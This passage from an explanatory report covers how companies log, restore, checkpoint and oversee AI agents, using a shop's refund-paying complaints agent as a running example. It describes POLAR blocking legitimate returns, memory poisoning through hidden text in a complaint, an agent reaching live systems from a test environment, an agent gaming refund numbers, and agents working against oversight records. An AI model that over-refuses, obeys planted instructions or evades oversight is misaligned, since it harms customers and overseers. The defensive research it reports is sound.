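| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

POLAR helped weaker models most in the airline tasks and often made stronger ones worse. In retail, it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may well have asked for. Refusing every return would prevent wrong refunds, but it would also leave much of customer service undone.

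The gains may not come from searching for ways to undo changes. In a separate test on the airline tasks, the researchers kept only entries that were exact inverses. The airline list has none, so POLAR blocked nearly all changes. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blocking almost everything worked about as well, perhaps because many of this weak model's changes were wrong. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the benchmark score doesn't measure prevented harm.

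POLAR's sequence of reversing steps is also only a hypothesis, because the tested version doesn't carry them out. But it can show staff which step has no known inverse, so they can correct a mistaken entry.

### Holding a message before it leaves

The shop can hold outgoing e-mails for an hour, as it can supplier orders. The agent sent its e-mail at 9:14 and the shop noticed the mistake at 10:05, so with a hold in place, staff would have had nine minutes left to delete the e-mail.

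Brown and Patterson used a delay for a related purpose in an e-mail system they built at Berkeley. Their software recorded incoming mail and users' actions so that an administrator could correct a past mistake. If a badly configured filter had rejected good mail, for example, the administrator could restore an earlier state, fix the filter and have the software replay everything since, so that the rejected mail would arrive. With 10,000 simulated users, restoring the earlier state took just under ten minutes, and the replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original events.

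Delivering a rejected message later could cause confusion, because the sender might already have received a rejection notice and telephoned instead. The system therefore delayed the final notice, typically by four hours, and first sent a provisional notice that delivery had failed and that the system would keep trying. If the administrator corrected the filter within that time, the message could still arrive normally. After the final notice had gone out, the system no longer delivered the message.

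After a replay, users could also find messages they had already read changed or missing. In these cases, the software put an explanation and an apology in their mailboxes. Brown and Patterson didn't try to recall e-mail that had gone out to the internet, which they called the most challenging of users' problems.

The shop's delay works only if the agent has no other way to send mail and somebody notices the mistake within the hour. Staff also have to stop the queue when they stop the agent. If they only ended the agent's process at 10:05, the mail server would still send the waiting e-mail at 10:14. An hour's delay also makes some messages useless, such as login codes.

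Delaying an action works better if someone reviews it before it takes effect. CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, told IT Brew about an agent that handles job forms for a cleaning service and could overwrite good records. He added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can intervene if there are signs of duplicates or overwriting.

### Rehearsing on a copy

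The shop could also give the agent a copy of the customer database and a mail server that stores messages without sending them. Staff would then find the wrong address in the e-mail before any customer received it. A cheaper option is to simulate the tools. Kang and colleagues describe ToolEmu as a research system that emulates tool calls in a sandbox before a company deploys an agent.

A successful rehearsal doesn't guarantee a successful live run, because a model can produce different output from the same complaint. The shop should therefore save the tool calls from the rehearsal and carry out exactly those, after checking that the customer's record hasn't changed since. The shop also can't copy the supplier's system, so unless the supplier offers a test version, the rehearsal shows only what order the agent would place, not how the supplier would respond.

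The copy must have no connection to the live systems, or the agent may reach them as PocketOS's agent did from its test environment.

### Limits on money and messages

Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent could take compensable actions without asking as long as it stays within an approved budget. The shop could apply this to refunds by setting a daily limit on their total, for instance 2,000 dollars, as well as its limit on each refund. If staff check the refunds every night and stop the agent when they find a fault, the shop can lose at most 2,000 dollars. If they take three days to notice, it can lose up to 6,000. The payment service has to enforce the daily limit across all of the shop's agents, because otherwise ten sub-agents could each refund 2,000 dollars a day.

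A dollar budget will not limit disclosure, because a single e-mail can reveal an address. The shop could instead restrict what the agent can send. For example, the mail server might accept only a fixed text with a few blanks, which the server fills in from the recipient's own record.

Even this wouldn't have prevented the disclosure, because the agent had already changed the customer's record to 21 Mill Lane and the server would have put that wrong address into the e-mail. The fixed text should leave out the address. If it does, and the agent can't alter the text or send mail any other way, the shop can guarantee that no e-mail from the agent contains another customer's address.

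### Asking a person first

A person can consider things that no fixed limit covers. Combs also helped set up an agent that schedules meetings for a sales team. Because the agent might invite the wrong person, it now presents the proposed schedule and asks whether the user is sure.

The protection that approval requests give depends on how carefully people read them. Most of the evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had cited an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

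A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

According to the blog Hyrax, people in a test by Anthropic stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic published these results to justify letting the classifier make more of the decisions, so an independent replication would be valuable. If the shop's employees were no more attentive than the people in the test, about six out of seven wrong e-mails would still go out.

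Many users let the agent act without asking for approval. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and Resilient Cyber reports a share of over 40% among people who have completed about 750 sessions. Experience may have taught people when they can trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

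Approval requests can also be too obscure for anyone to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some cases involved both. For instance, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the program will do. The study can't show how often approval fails, because it doesn't count cases where a user stopped a mistake.

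Asking users for confirmation less often could make them more attentive. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to recover from. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic found only 0.8% of agents' actions were apparently irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user eight times per thousand actions. The complaints agent would ask far more often, because it sends an e-mail about nearly every complaint.

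A model could also decide which requests to allow and which to refer to the user. For the user study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. But some people want a say even in actions that their task requires. A user who has asked an agent to book a ride to the airport may still want to confirm the booking.

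People may examine a whole plan more carefully than a single step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch. But a plan does contain enough information for a person to judge it.

The shop could therefore have the agent prepare all four steps before carrying out any. An employee would see the complaint, the old and new addresses, the order, the refund and the text of the e-mail on one screen. A simple program could highlight 21 Mill Lane because it appears under another customer's name. The agent would send the e-mail last, following Zhai and colleagues' advice to postpone irreversible steps. Checking 300 complaints a day at two minutes each would take ten hours. The shop might instead send routine acknowledgements from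 a fixed text without review, and have staff check only the complaints where the agent's reply would promise something.

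## Restarting an agent from a saved state

Restoring the customer table and cancelling the supplier order don't change the complaints agent itself. After the shop changes customer 4711's address back to 12 Mill Lane, the agent's memory may still contain a note that the customer has moved to 21 Mill Lane, so the agent could make the same edit again the next day. The shop can also return the agent to a saved state, known as a checkpoint, but this doesn't recover any money the agent has paid out since the checkpoint.

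A company might restart an agent from a checkpoint because the agent crashed partway through a long task, or to let it try again from a point before it made a mistake.

### What a checkpoint contains

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restart agents and sorted them by what they restore:

| Type of checkpoint | What it restores | Systems |
|---|---|---|
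| Workflow | The conversation, results so far and steps still to do | LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex Workflows, Google ADK, Microsoft Agent Framework |
| Working files | The project's files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Hermes, Cline, Gemini CLI, Claude Code |
| Whole machine | All files and running programs | E2B, CRAB, DeltaBox |

LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, divides a task into steps and can save a checkpoint after each one. When it restarts from a checkpoint, it reruns every step after it, including the tool calls. The coding agent Cline saves the project's files after each file change or command, and the user can restore the files, the task history, or both. E2B, which provides isolated machines for agents, copies a whole running machine and can start several new ones from the same copy.

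AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced a preview that saves an agent's files when its session stops and restores them when the session resumes. Each session can store up to 1 GB, and AWS keeps the files for 14 days of inactivity.

No type of checkpoint restores everything the agent depends on. In simplified form, Wu and colleagues describe the result of a restart as

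(saved parts from the time of the checkpoint, other parts of the agent from some other time, the outside world as it is now)

Restoring only part of an agent's state can combine parts that never existed together. Suppose the agent drafts a letter, corrects the address in it and notes that it has checked the address. If somebody then restores the earlier draft but keeps the note, the agent may rely on the note and send the letter with the wrong address. Restoring a copy of the whole machine would avoid this mismatch, because the draft and the note would come from the same moment. But the copy would still leave out the payment service and the customer's mailbox, which is why Wu and colleagues conclude that broader checkpoints don't guarantee a safe recovery.

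### A second attempt with notes from the first

Restarting can help an agent a great deal when its work consists of files. The research system AgentRewind, which is unrelated to Rubrik's Agent Rewind, saves the conversation and the working files each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a summary of what it has learned. The software restores the files and the conversation, then adds the summary so the agent can avoid repeating its mistake.

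Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested the system on 82 engineering tasks that they had adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task had between 5 and 12 requirements, and the agent had to meet all of them to succeed. They also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. All these results are for GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent carries on without rewinding | 62.2% |
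| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no summary | 51.2% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than not rewinding. If rewinding restores an agent's conversation but not its files, the agent has to work with changes it has no record of making. Without the summary, it may well repeat the same mistake.

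In one task, run with a smaller model, the agent had to repair software while preserving six deliberately damaged test files, but a wrong setting caused it to overwrite them. When it could only continue from that point, it created new damaged files that didn't match the originals. When it had to start over after each failure, it got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 new attempts. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before it overwrote the files, kept its repairs and completed the task.

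Zhuang and colleagues also let the agent retry 50 failed runs from the point of failure. It completed 15 with AgentRewind and four without. The gain was much smaller on the original tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks they had adapted, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Their own tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which probably favours a system that can restore files.

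AgentRewind restores only the agent's working directory. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. AgentRewind takes the results of steps before the chosen checkpoint from a log instead of repeating them. But if the agent paid a refund after that checkpoint, rewinding doesn't reverse it, and the restored conversation contains no record of it unless the agent mentioned it in the summary.

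### Restoring an agent's memory

Amazon describes AgentCore Memory, a service for agents on AWS, as a way for an agent to build an understanding of its users and learn from past experiences. A false entry in such a memory can affect many later tasks, and security researchers call planting one memory poisoning. Suppose hidden text in a complaint leads the agent to save a note that the shop refunds 80 dollars to anyone who reports a noisy machine. The agent might follow this note for weeks after the complaint is closed.

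On 16 September 2026, the backup firm Cohesity announced Agent Resilience, a product it says can return an agent's memory and configuration to a known-good state after corruption, a wrong setting or malicious activity (Cohesity, 2026). It uses the same snapshots and unalterable backups as the firm's existing products, and can also restore the databases and file systems that an agent works with. The first version supports Amazon Bedrock, with Microsoft's and Google's platforms to follow. According to Help Net Security's *Cohesity adds recovery capabilities for AI agents and the data they manage*, an agent's behaviour also depends on its credentials, guardrails and workflows, but the first version protects only the agent's memory and configuration.

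Cohesity first offered the product to selected customers and aimed for general availability by the end of 2026. It apparently wasn't generally available by AWS's re:Invent 2026 conference. Voice&Data's *Cohesity Technology extends AWS backup across hybrid IT* and DQ Channels' *Cohesity Data Protection bridges AWS backup with on-premises environments* both list it among the technologies Cohesity was showing there, but neither mentions a general release. Both add credentials, guardrails and workflows to what the product is "designed to protect", but that wording doesn't make clear whether customers could already restore them.

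If the shop restored the agent's memory to last Monday, the false note from Tuesday would disappear, but the shop would not recover the refunds the agent had paid because of it. The complaint with the hidden text would still be in the shop's files, so the agent could save the same note again the next time it read the complaint. The restore would also delete useful notes saved since Monday, such as a customer's preference for phone calls.

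The shop has to know when the false note arrived, because any copy saved after that, such as Wednesday's, would contain it too. Cohesity's "known-good state" can therefore be identified only if someone knows what went wrong and when it started. An agent that has lost a week of memory may also lose track of which complaints it has settled.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose another customer's complaint is justified and the shop owes her 80 dollars. The agent's software saves a checkpoint, and the agent crashes just after paying the refund:

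| Time | Event | Refund in the agent's record | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20:00 | The software saves a checkpoint | No | 0 dollars |
| 10:20:02 | The agent requests a refund with reference A71, and the payment service pays | Not yet saved | 80 dollars |
| 10:20:03 | The agent crashes | Lost | 80 dollars |
| 10:20:30 | The software restarts the agent from the checkpoint | No | 80 dollars |
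| 10:20:33 | The agent requests a refund with reference F28, and the payment service pays | Not yet saved | 160 dollars |

Each request was valid, each refund was below the shop's limit of 100 dollars, and the agent followed its record. The mistake happened because the record was set back 30 seconds and the payment service wasn't. This is the output commit problem, as with the bank that lost its record of a cash machine payout.

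Ordinary software has a similar problem whenever a reply gets lost. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request. The payment service stores each key with the result of the request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again. If the restarted agent had reused the key A71, the customer would have received 80 dollars.

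But the software saved the checkpoint before the key A71 existed, so the agent generated a new key, F28. The payment service had no way to match F28 to the same refund.

### Ten restarts and ten duplicate payments

Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this failure in *ACRFence* (March 2026). Two of them also worked on AgentSight, the program that records agents from the operating system. They used the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that could detect repeated keys. The bank paid twice in all ten trials in which they restarted the agent from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. It did not pay twice in any of the ten trials without a restart.

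The comparison is good evidence that the restart caused the duplicates, rather than a tendency of the model to pay twice. But the test was small and used only one model. If a restart led to a duplicate only 75% of the time, about one in 18 such experiments would still produce ten duplicates out of ten. The test also doesn't measure how often live agents crash in the short gap between a payment and the next checkpoint.

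Zheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the way models work. Existing protections rely on a program sending the same request again, but a model may word it differently, even on settings meant to make its output repeatable, because of rounding differences in the hardware. This is only part of the explanation, because an ordinary program that drew a random key after its checkpoint would also draw a different one after a restart. That program would still send the same amount to the same recipient, however, whereas a model might change the amount to 85 dollars the second time.

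Zheng and colleagues point out that a dishonest recipient who controls one of the agent's tools could deliberately cause the crash after each payment. The duplicates would be hard to find in an audit because each has its own reference. A restarted agent could also reuse a single-use approval, so the service that receives an approval must record that it has been used.

The researchers also collected reports of problems with tool calls in 12 agent frameworks and products, some of which are also on the list in *Safe to Resume?*. They found at least one report for each and about 45 in all, including duplicate e-mails sent by CrewAI and repeated charges in the automation program n8n. None of the 12 ensured that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Most of the reports come from users, and some concern faults other than restarts, such as an undo function in Cursor that also reverted other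 agents' work. The reports show that the problem is widespread, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restart, a second model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as the reference and the time. If the new call meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without sending the new call. If the call differed, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly chose to start a new line of work.

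The researchers haven't built this yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deceived. Some legitimate requests would also be hard to judge. If a customer bought two faulty machines, the shop may owe her two refunds of 80 dollars, and the second request would look much like a repeat of the first.

### Frameworks that repeat finished work

A duplicate can also arise without any contribution from the model. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five frameworks behave when a workflow resumes after a crash or a pause. The tests used fixed programs in place of a language model, so any repeated action came from the framework. For three of the frameworks, Khan compared the results with the documentation:

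| Framework | What the documentation tells developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Completed work won't run again | Completed steps with outside effects ran again |
| LangGraph | Results of completed tasks are saved and reused | Work ran once across a pause, but saved work ran again after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Work before a pause may run again, so make it safe to repeat | It ran again, as documented |

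The other two frameworks were pydantic-graph and AutoGen AgentChat. Pydantic-graph couldn't resume after a crash mid-step, and AutoGen AgentChat was the only framework that rejected saved data after someone had tampered with it. The same refund workflow may therefore behave differently when a developer moves it to another framework, without producing an error. LlamaIndex's rule is inconvenient, but developers who read it know that the refund needs protection.

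Khan sets out six properties a framework should have. After a restart, it should continue from the last saved state and carry out each outside action at most once. It should refuse to save invalid data, use each human answer once, and make the same recovery decision whenever it has the same saved record. If someone deliberately returns to a decision and answers it differently, the new answer should take effect. No two of the frameworks had the same pattern of strengths and failures.

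When several processes acted at once, one human approval could trigger the same action many times. Khan had several processes resume the same workflow, which was paused until a person answered a request to approve an action. In 36 of 40 set-ups, every process carried out the action, and in the other four at least 93% did. If ten copies of the shop's approval software all picked up Maria's "yes" to a refund, the customer could receive ten refunds. Khan fixed this by requiring each process to claim the approval in a shared database before acting, so that only the first could proceed.

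Khan also proves that a framework can't always tell a repeat from a new request. If it receives the same answer twice, the second copy may be an accidental repeat, which it should ignore, or a deliberate request to run that step again. When the copies are identical, the framework has no information to tell these cases apart, so any fixed rule will be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the framework acts with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* when the request is new and 1 − *p* when it is a repeat, so it can't be right more than half the time in both cases. The sender has to add something that distinguishes the two, such as an idempotency key.

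Khan, an independent researcher, makes no claim about how often these failures occur in practice, and other people can't easily repeat the tests until the code is public. The results apply to specific versions of the frameworks, and some behaviour changed between releases. Two other LangGraph faults that users had reported were gone in the version Khan tested.

### How to restart the complaints agent safely

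The shop can prevent the second refund by having ordinary software, instead of the model, create the key. Before each payment, the software creates a key from the complaint and refund numbers, such as "complaint 93, refund 1". It saves the key, the amount and the recipient in a log that restarting the agent doesn't affect, and only then sends the request. When the reply arrives, the software adds it to the log.

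If the agent now crashes and restarts from a checkpoint before the payment, what the software should do depends on the log:

| When the agent crashes | What the log contains | What the software does after the restart | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software logs the request | Nothing | Logs and sends the request when the agent makes it | 80 dollars |
| After logging, before sending | Request without a reply | Sends the logged request, and the service pays | 80 dollars |
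| After payment, before logging the reply | Request without a reply | Sends the logged request, and the service returns the earlier result | 80 dollars |
| After logging the reply | Request and reply | Sends nothing and gives the agent the logged reply | 80 dollars |

The software can't distinguish the second case from the third, but the key makes the same response correct in both. The software must send the logged request rather than a new one from the model. If the restarted agent requests 85 dollars for the same complaint, the software should stop and refer the case to a person.

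The software should also add a record of what has already happened to the restarted agent's conversation, such as "80 dollars refunded at 10:20:02". The key protects the payment even if the agent ignores this record, but it doesn't protect anything else. Without the record, the agent might offer the customer a voucher instead, which would count as a new action with its own key. AgentRewind's poor results without its summary also suggest that an agent works worse without information about its earlier attempt.

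Some services don't accept keys. If the agent crashes while sending an e-mail through such a service, the log may show a request without a reply, and the shop can't find out whether the e-mail was sent by repeating the request. It could check the sent-mail folder. If that doesn't settle the question, it has to risk either the customer getting the message twice or her never getting it. A second copy of an apology does little harm, so the software could send it again. For an order to a supplier who doesn't recognise repeats, a phone call would be wiser.

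With these precautions, the shop can guarantee that each numbered refund is paid at most once, however often the agent restarts and whatever the model writes. The guarantee requires that the log survives the crash, that every payment passes through the software that assigns the keys, and that the payment service keeps each key for as long as the shop might restart an agent from a checkpoint saved before the payment. If the service deletes keys after a day, a restart from last week's checkpoint could lead to a second payment unless the log already contains the reply. The agent also must not be able to choose the refund number, or it could request "complaint 93, refund 2" and get another 80 dollars.

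## What the tools contribute to human oversight

Suppose the shop puts Maria in charge of the complaints agent. To oversee it, she needs to know which agents are running, understand what they did and intervene before the harm grows. The shop also needs to be able to hold someone responsible afterwards. The tools help with each of these four abilities, but leave gaps in all of them:

| Ability | Tools that help | What they leave open |
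|---|---|---|
| Know what runs | Inventories and searches of clouds, identities, networks and code | Agents in scripts, purchased software and unconnected accounts |
| Understand what it did | Traces, audit logs, recordings from the operating system | Details that nobody chose to record, and the reason for an action |
| Intervene in time | Alarms, blocks, revoked credentials, holds, restores, compensating actions | Slow detection and decisions, and irreversible effects |
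| Hold someone responsible | Separate agent identities, named owners, records of approvals | Whether the named person could have prevented the mistake |

Discovery, logging and undo can't make up for one another's weaknesses. Even the best restore tool doesn't help against an agent that nobody knows about, and a complete log doesn't stop an agent's actions. Undo is a late form of intervention because someone must first notice an action and decide that it was a mistake.

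### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act requires parts of these abilities, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act doesn't define "agent". An agent falls under the Act's general definition of an AI system, and its risk class depends on what it is used for.

Under this classification, an agent that answers customers and pays refunds has to meet rules on transparency and data protection. It becomes high-risk if it helps make decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that screens job applications is already high-risk. The complaints agent is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules, but that could change if the shop also let it judge whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

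The high-risk rules will also start later than planned, under an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit assessment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

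### Records, a stop and the word "reverse"

Four articles of the Act matter most for agent tools. They distinguish between a provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own use may be both.

| Article | Records | Stopping | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
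| 14 | No separate duty to keep logs | People must be able to interrupt the system | People must be able to reverse its "output" |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs for at least six months | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs for at least six months | The deployer must suspend use in certain cases | Not mentioned |

Logs required by Article 12 must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where logs must identify the people who verified a match. For other systems, it has no explicit requirement to record the inputs of each tool call or the name of the person who approved the call.

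Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) sets out the provider's duty under Article 19, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains the matching duty for deployers. Some default retention periods, such as CloudTrail's free 90-day history, are much shorter than this minimum.

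Article 26 covers logs that the AI system generates. The agent's trace seems to be such a log, so a company that keeps only a sample of its traces may not comply. It is less clear whether a cloud provider's audit log counts, since the provider writes it independently of the agent. Keeping everything is also risky. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a log contains the data it is supposed to protect, which creates a conflict with data protection law.

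The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to requiring undo. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the article doesn't prescribe the same controls for every system.

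The word "reverse" could mislead a company shopping for a rollback product, because it applies to a system's outputs, and the Act's examples of those are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. An employee can reverse an agent's decision to refuse a customer credit by granting the credit, but if the agent has already paid 80 dollars to the wrong person, reversing the decision doesn't bring the money back. Article 14 doesn't mention snapshots, compensating actions or a time limit for recovery. A lawyer could argue that effective oversight of an agent requires them, but the text doesn't settle the point.

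Under the stop requirement, the system has to come to a halt "in a safe state". Ending the complaints agent's process halfway through a complaint wouldn't achieve that. A safe stop might require finishing or cancelling any open order first.

Deployers also have duties that software cannot perform for them. Under Article 26, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk covered by the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, before anyone else.

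### Why a log may not be enough

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the logging duty in Article 12, but doesn't support oversight if people can't use it to answer the question that matters. For the shop, that question might be whether the customer was owed a refund. An entry showing that the payment succeeded doesn't answer it, however long the shop keeps the entry. The entry would have to be linked to the complaint, the order and the refund rule.

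Logs that cover only the agent also miss failures among the people around it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Suppose the agent sends a doubtful refund to a review queue, a reviewer assumes her colleague is checking the queue, and the software pays the refund after an hour because nobody has objected. The agent's log would show that it correctly referred the refund to a person, but not that nobody reviewed it.

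A better record would state who received the request, what information they had, what they decided and why. Nannini and colleagues think high-risk agents need such records because a company otherwise can't show that people used the controls it gave them. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes a similar point about the organisation charts that companies tend to offer as proof of oversight, and recommends specifying the reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the case goes next.

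*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that a company that has people review everything its agent does may comply with the wording of Article 14 but loses the benefit the article is meant to bring. The evidence on approval habits, though mostly about programmers, makes this plausible.

For the first of Maria's abilities, Nannini and colleagues suggest a broader inventory than most discovery tools provide. They consider it a provider's basic task to list all of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The shop's list would then have to include the supplier, the payment service and the customers, as well as the agent's name and owner.

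They also recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at regular intervals, so that a provider can tell whether the agent's behaviour has drifted from what the provider originally assessed. Checkpoints are therefore useful for more than restarting an agent. If refunds doubled in March, the shop could compare the agent's memory from February and April and look for the note that changed its behaviour.

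### Guidance outside the AI Act

The shop has duties towards its customers even if its agent isn't high-risk. Nannini and colleagues describe 71 pages of guidance on agents that the Spanish data protection authority published on 18 February 2026. The authority holds that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides why and how it uses personal data remains legally responsible for that use, however independently the agent acts. The Dutch authority took the same view of responsibility that month.

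The Spanish guidance also adapts Willison's "lethal trifecta". It recommends human oversight for any agent that processes untrusted input, can access sensitive data and takes actions that affect people, as the complaints agent may well do.

The authority calls for agent memory to have strict retention periods and to be separated by user and purpose. People must also be able to have their data erased from it. Erasure complicates rollback. If the shop deletes a customer's data at her request on Tuesday, then restores the agent's memory from Monday's snapshot on Thursday, her data comes back. The shop needs a separate list of completed erasures to reapply after every restore, and that list should contain as little personal data as possible.

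Singapore's framework specifically for AI agents requires traceability and auditability, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Both requirements concern records. The survey also stresses that the EU AI Act prescribes results, such as traceability and oversight, and leaves the technical design to companies. A vendor may therefore reasonably claim that its product helps companies comply with the Act, but buying it doesn't establish compliance.

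In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked the public for information about securing AI agents. The request does not require companies to log, stop or reverse anything.

### Who answers for a mistake

A log can identify the agent that paid a refund, but the agent can't meaningfully explain itself to a customer or accept the consequences, so the shop has to connect the agent's action to a person who can.

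Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a signed record that makes this connection. When a piece of work is finished, software collects the logs of all the agent sessions that contributed to it, hashes each log, and puts the hashes into one statement with the result, the models and the tools. The statement must name an owner and can name reviewers. Before a change goes live, another program checks the statement and can refuse the change, for example if company rules require a reviewer and the statement lists none.

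The design is sensible, but Kainan and Hershman don't report a live deployment. They also acknowledge that, as with CloudTrail's signed digests, a valid signature doesn't prove that the statement is complete or true.

One of their own examples shows how easily a company could fill in the owner field without making anybody responsible. A support agent applies a 14-day refund policy and refuses a refund within 17 seconds. The record lists a shared address, "support-platform@myorg.com", as the owner and names no reviewer. A customer who wanted to challenge the refusal would still have to find a person with the authority to change it.

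Responsibility is harder to trace when agents delegate work to one another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes keeping the entire chain of delegation with each request. The last agent in the chain may do only what everyone before it was allowed to do. If Maria may correct addresses and pay refunds but gives the complaints agent only the right to pay refunds, no sub-agent of the complaints agent can correct an address on her authority. The log would show Maria, the complaints agent and the sub-agent in order.

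Tallam also lets the controlling software do more than allow or block a request. It can pause the agent, refer the case to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the request, postpone it or roll it back. In tests of the central part of the software, the limits on delegated permissions held in every trial. Tallam hasn't yet tested a full system on a benchmark with live agents, so those results are little evidence of how well people could use it during an incident.

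Even a perfect chain that begins with Maria doesn't show that she is to blame. If she received 400 alarms that morning and had no permission to stop refunds, the shop made her responsible without giving her control. Article 26 requires that a named overseer also have authority and support. An investigation should therefore examine the overseer's working conditions, including how many cases she had to check.

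### Infrastructure that several companies share

A company can log and restore its own systems, but it can't make a supplier recognise its agents or return its money. Alan Chan and colleagues argue for solving such problems jointly. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out where agents are used and what they do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends this to technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents. It compares them to HTTPS, which protects web traffic only because browsers and websites both support it.

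Chan and colleagues propose shared infrastructure that would connect actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and remedy harmful actions. The last function includes rollbacks, by which they mean tools that can void or undo an agent's actions, including those that affect another organisation.

For the shop's order, this would require the supplier to recognise that order 8841 came from an agent, know which company is responsible for it, and be able to tell an authorised cancellation from a fraudulent one. The two companies would also have to agree how long the order can be reversed and who pays if the supplier has already packed the machine.

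Longer reversal periods disadvantage the supplier. If the shop could take back any payment for a week, the supplier couldn't safely spend the money or send the goods until the week was over. A dishonest buyer might also wait for the delivery, then take back the payment and blame an agent. A supplier might reasonably offer a short period for small orders, charge for a longer one and refuse it for custom-made goods.

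Sharing information about incidents may be easier than sharing the power to undo an agent's actions. In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox. It could have used a common reporting channel instead, if one had existed. If the agent's requests had included an identifier linked to a contact at OpenAI, the Australian agency would have known whom to ask once it noticed them. Neither the channel nor the identifier would have reversed the access to the files.

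Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works about agents that keep information from one task to the next. They found more work on storing and retrieving this information than on governing it or recovering from errors in it, and they describe rollback as the rarest capability. They don't claim their collection is complete, but it is large enough to suggest a real imbalance.

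### When the agent works against the record

Many of the tools are designed on the assumption that an agent may make mistakes but won't interfere with the people trying to correct them. For example, a trace, and any undo tool that works from it, covers only the tool calls that the agent's software reports. The assumption is often reasonable if the agent is merely confused.

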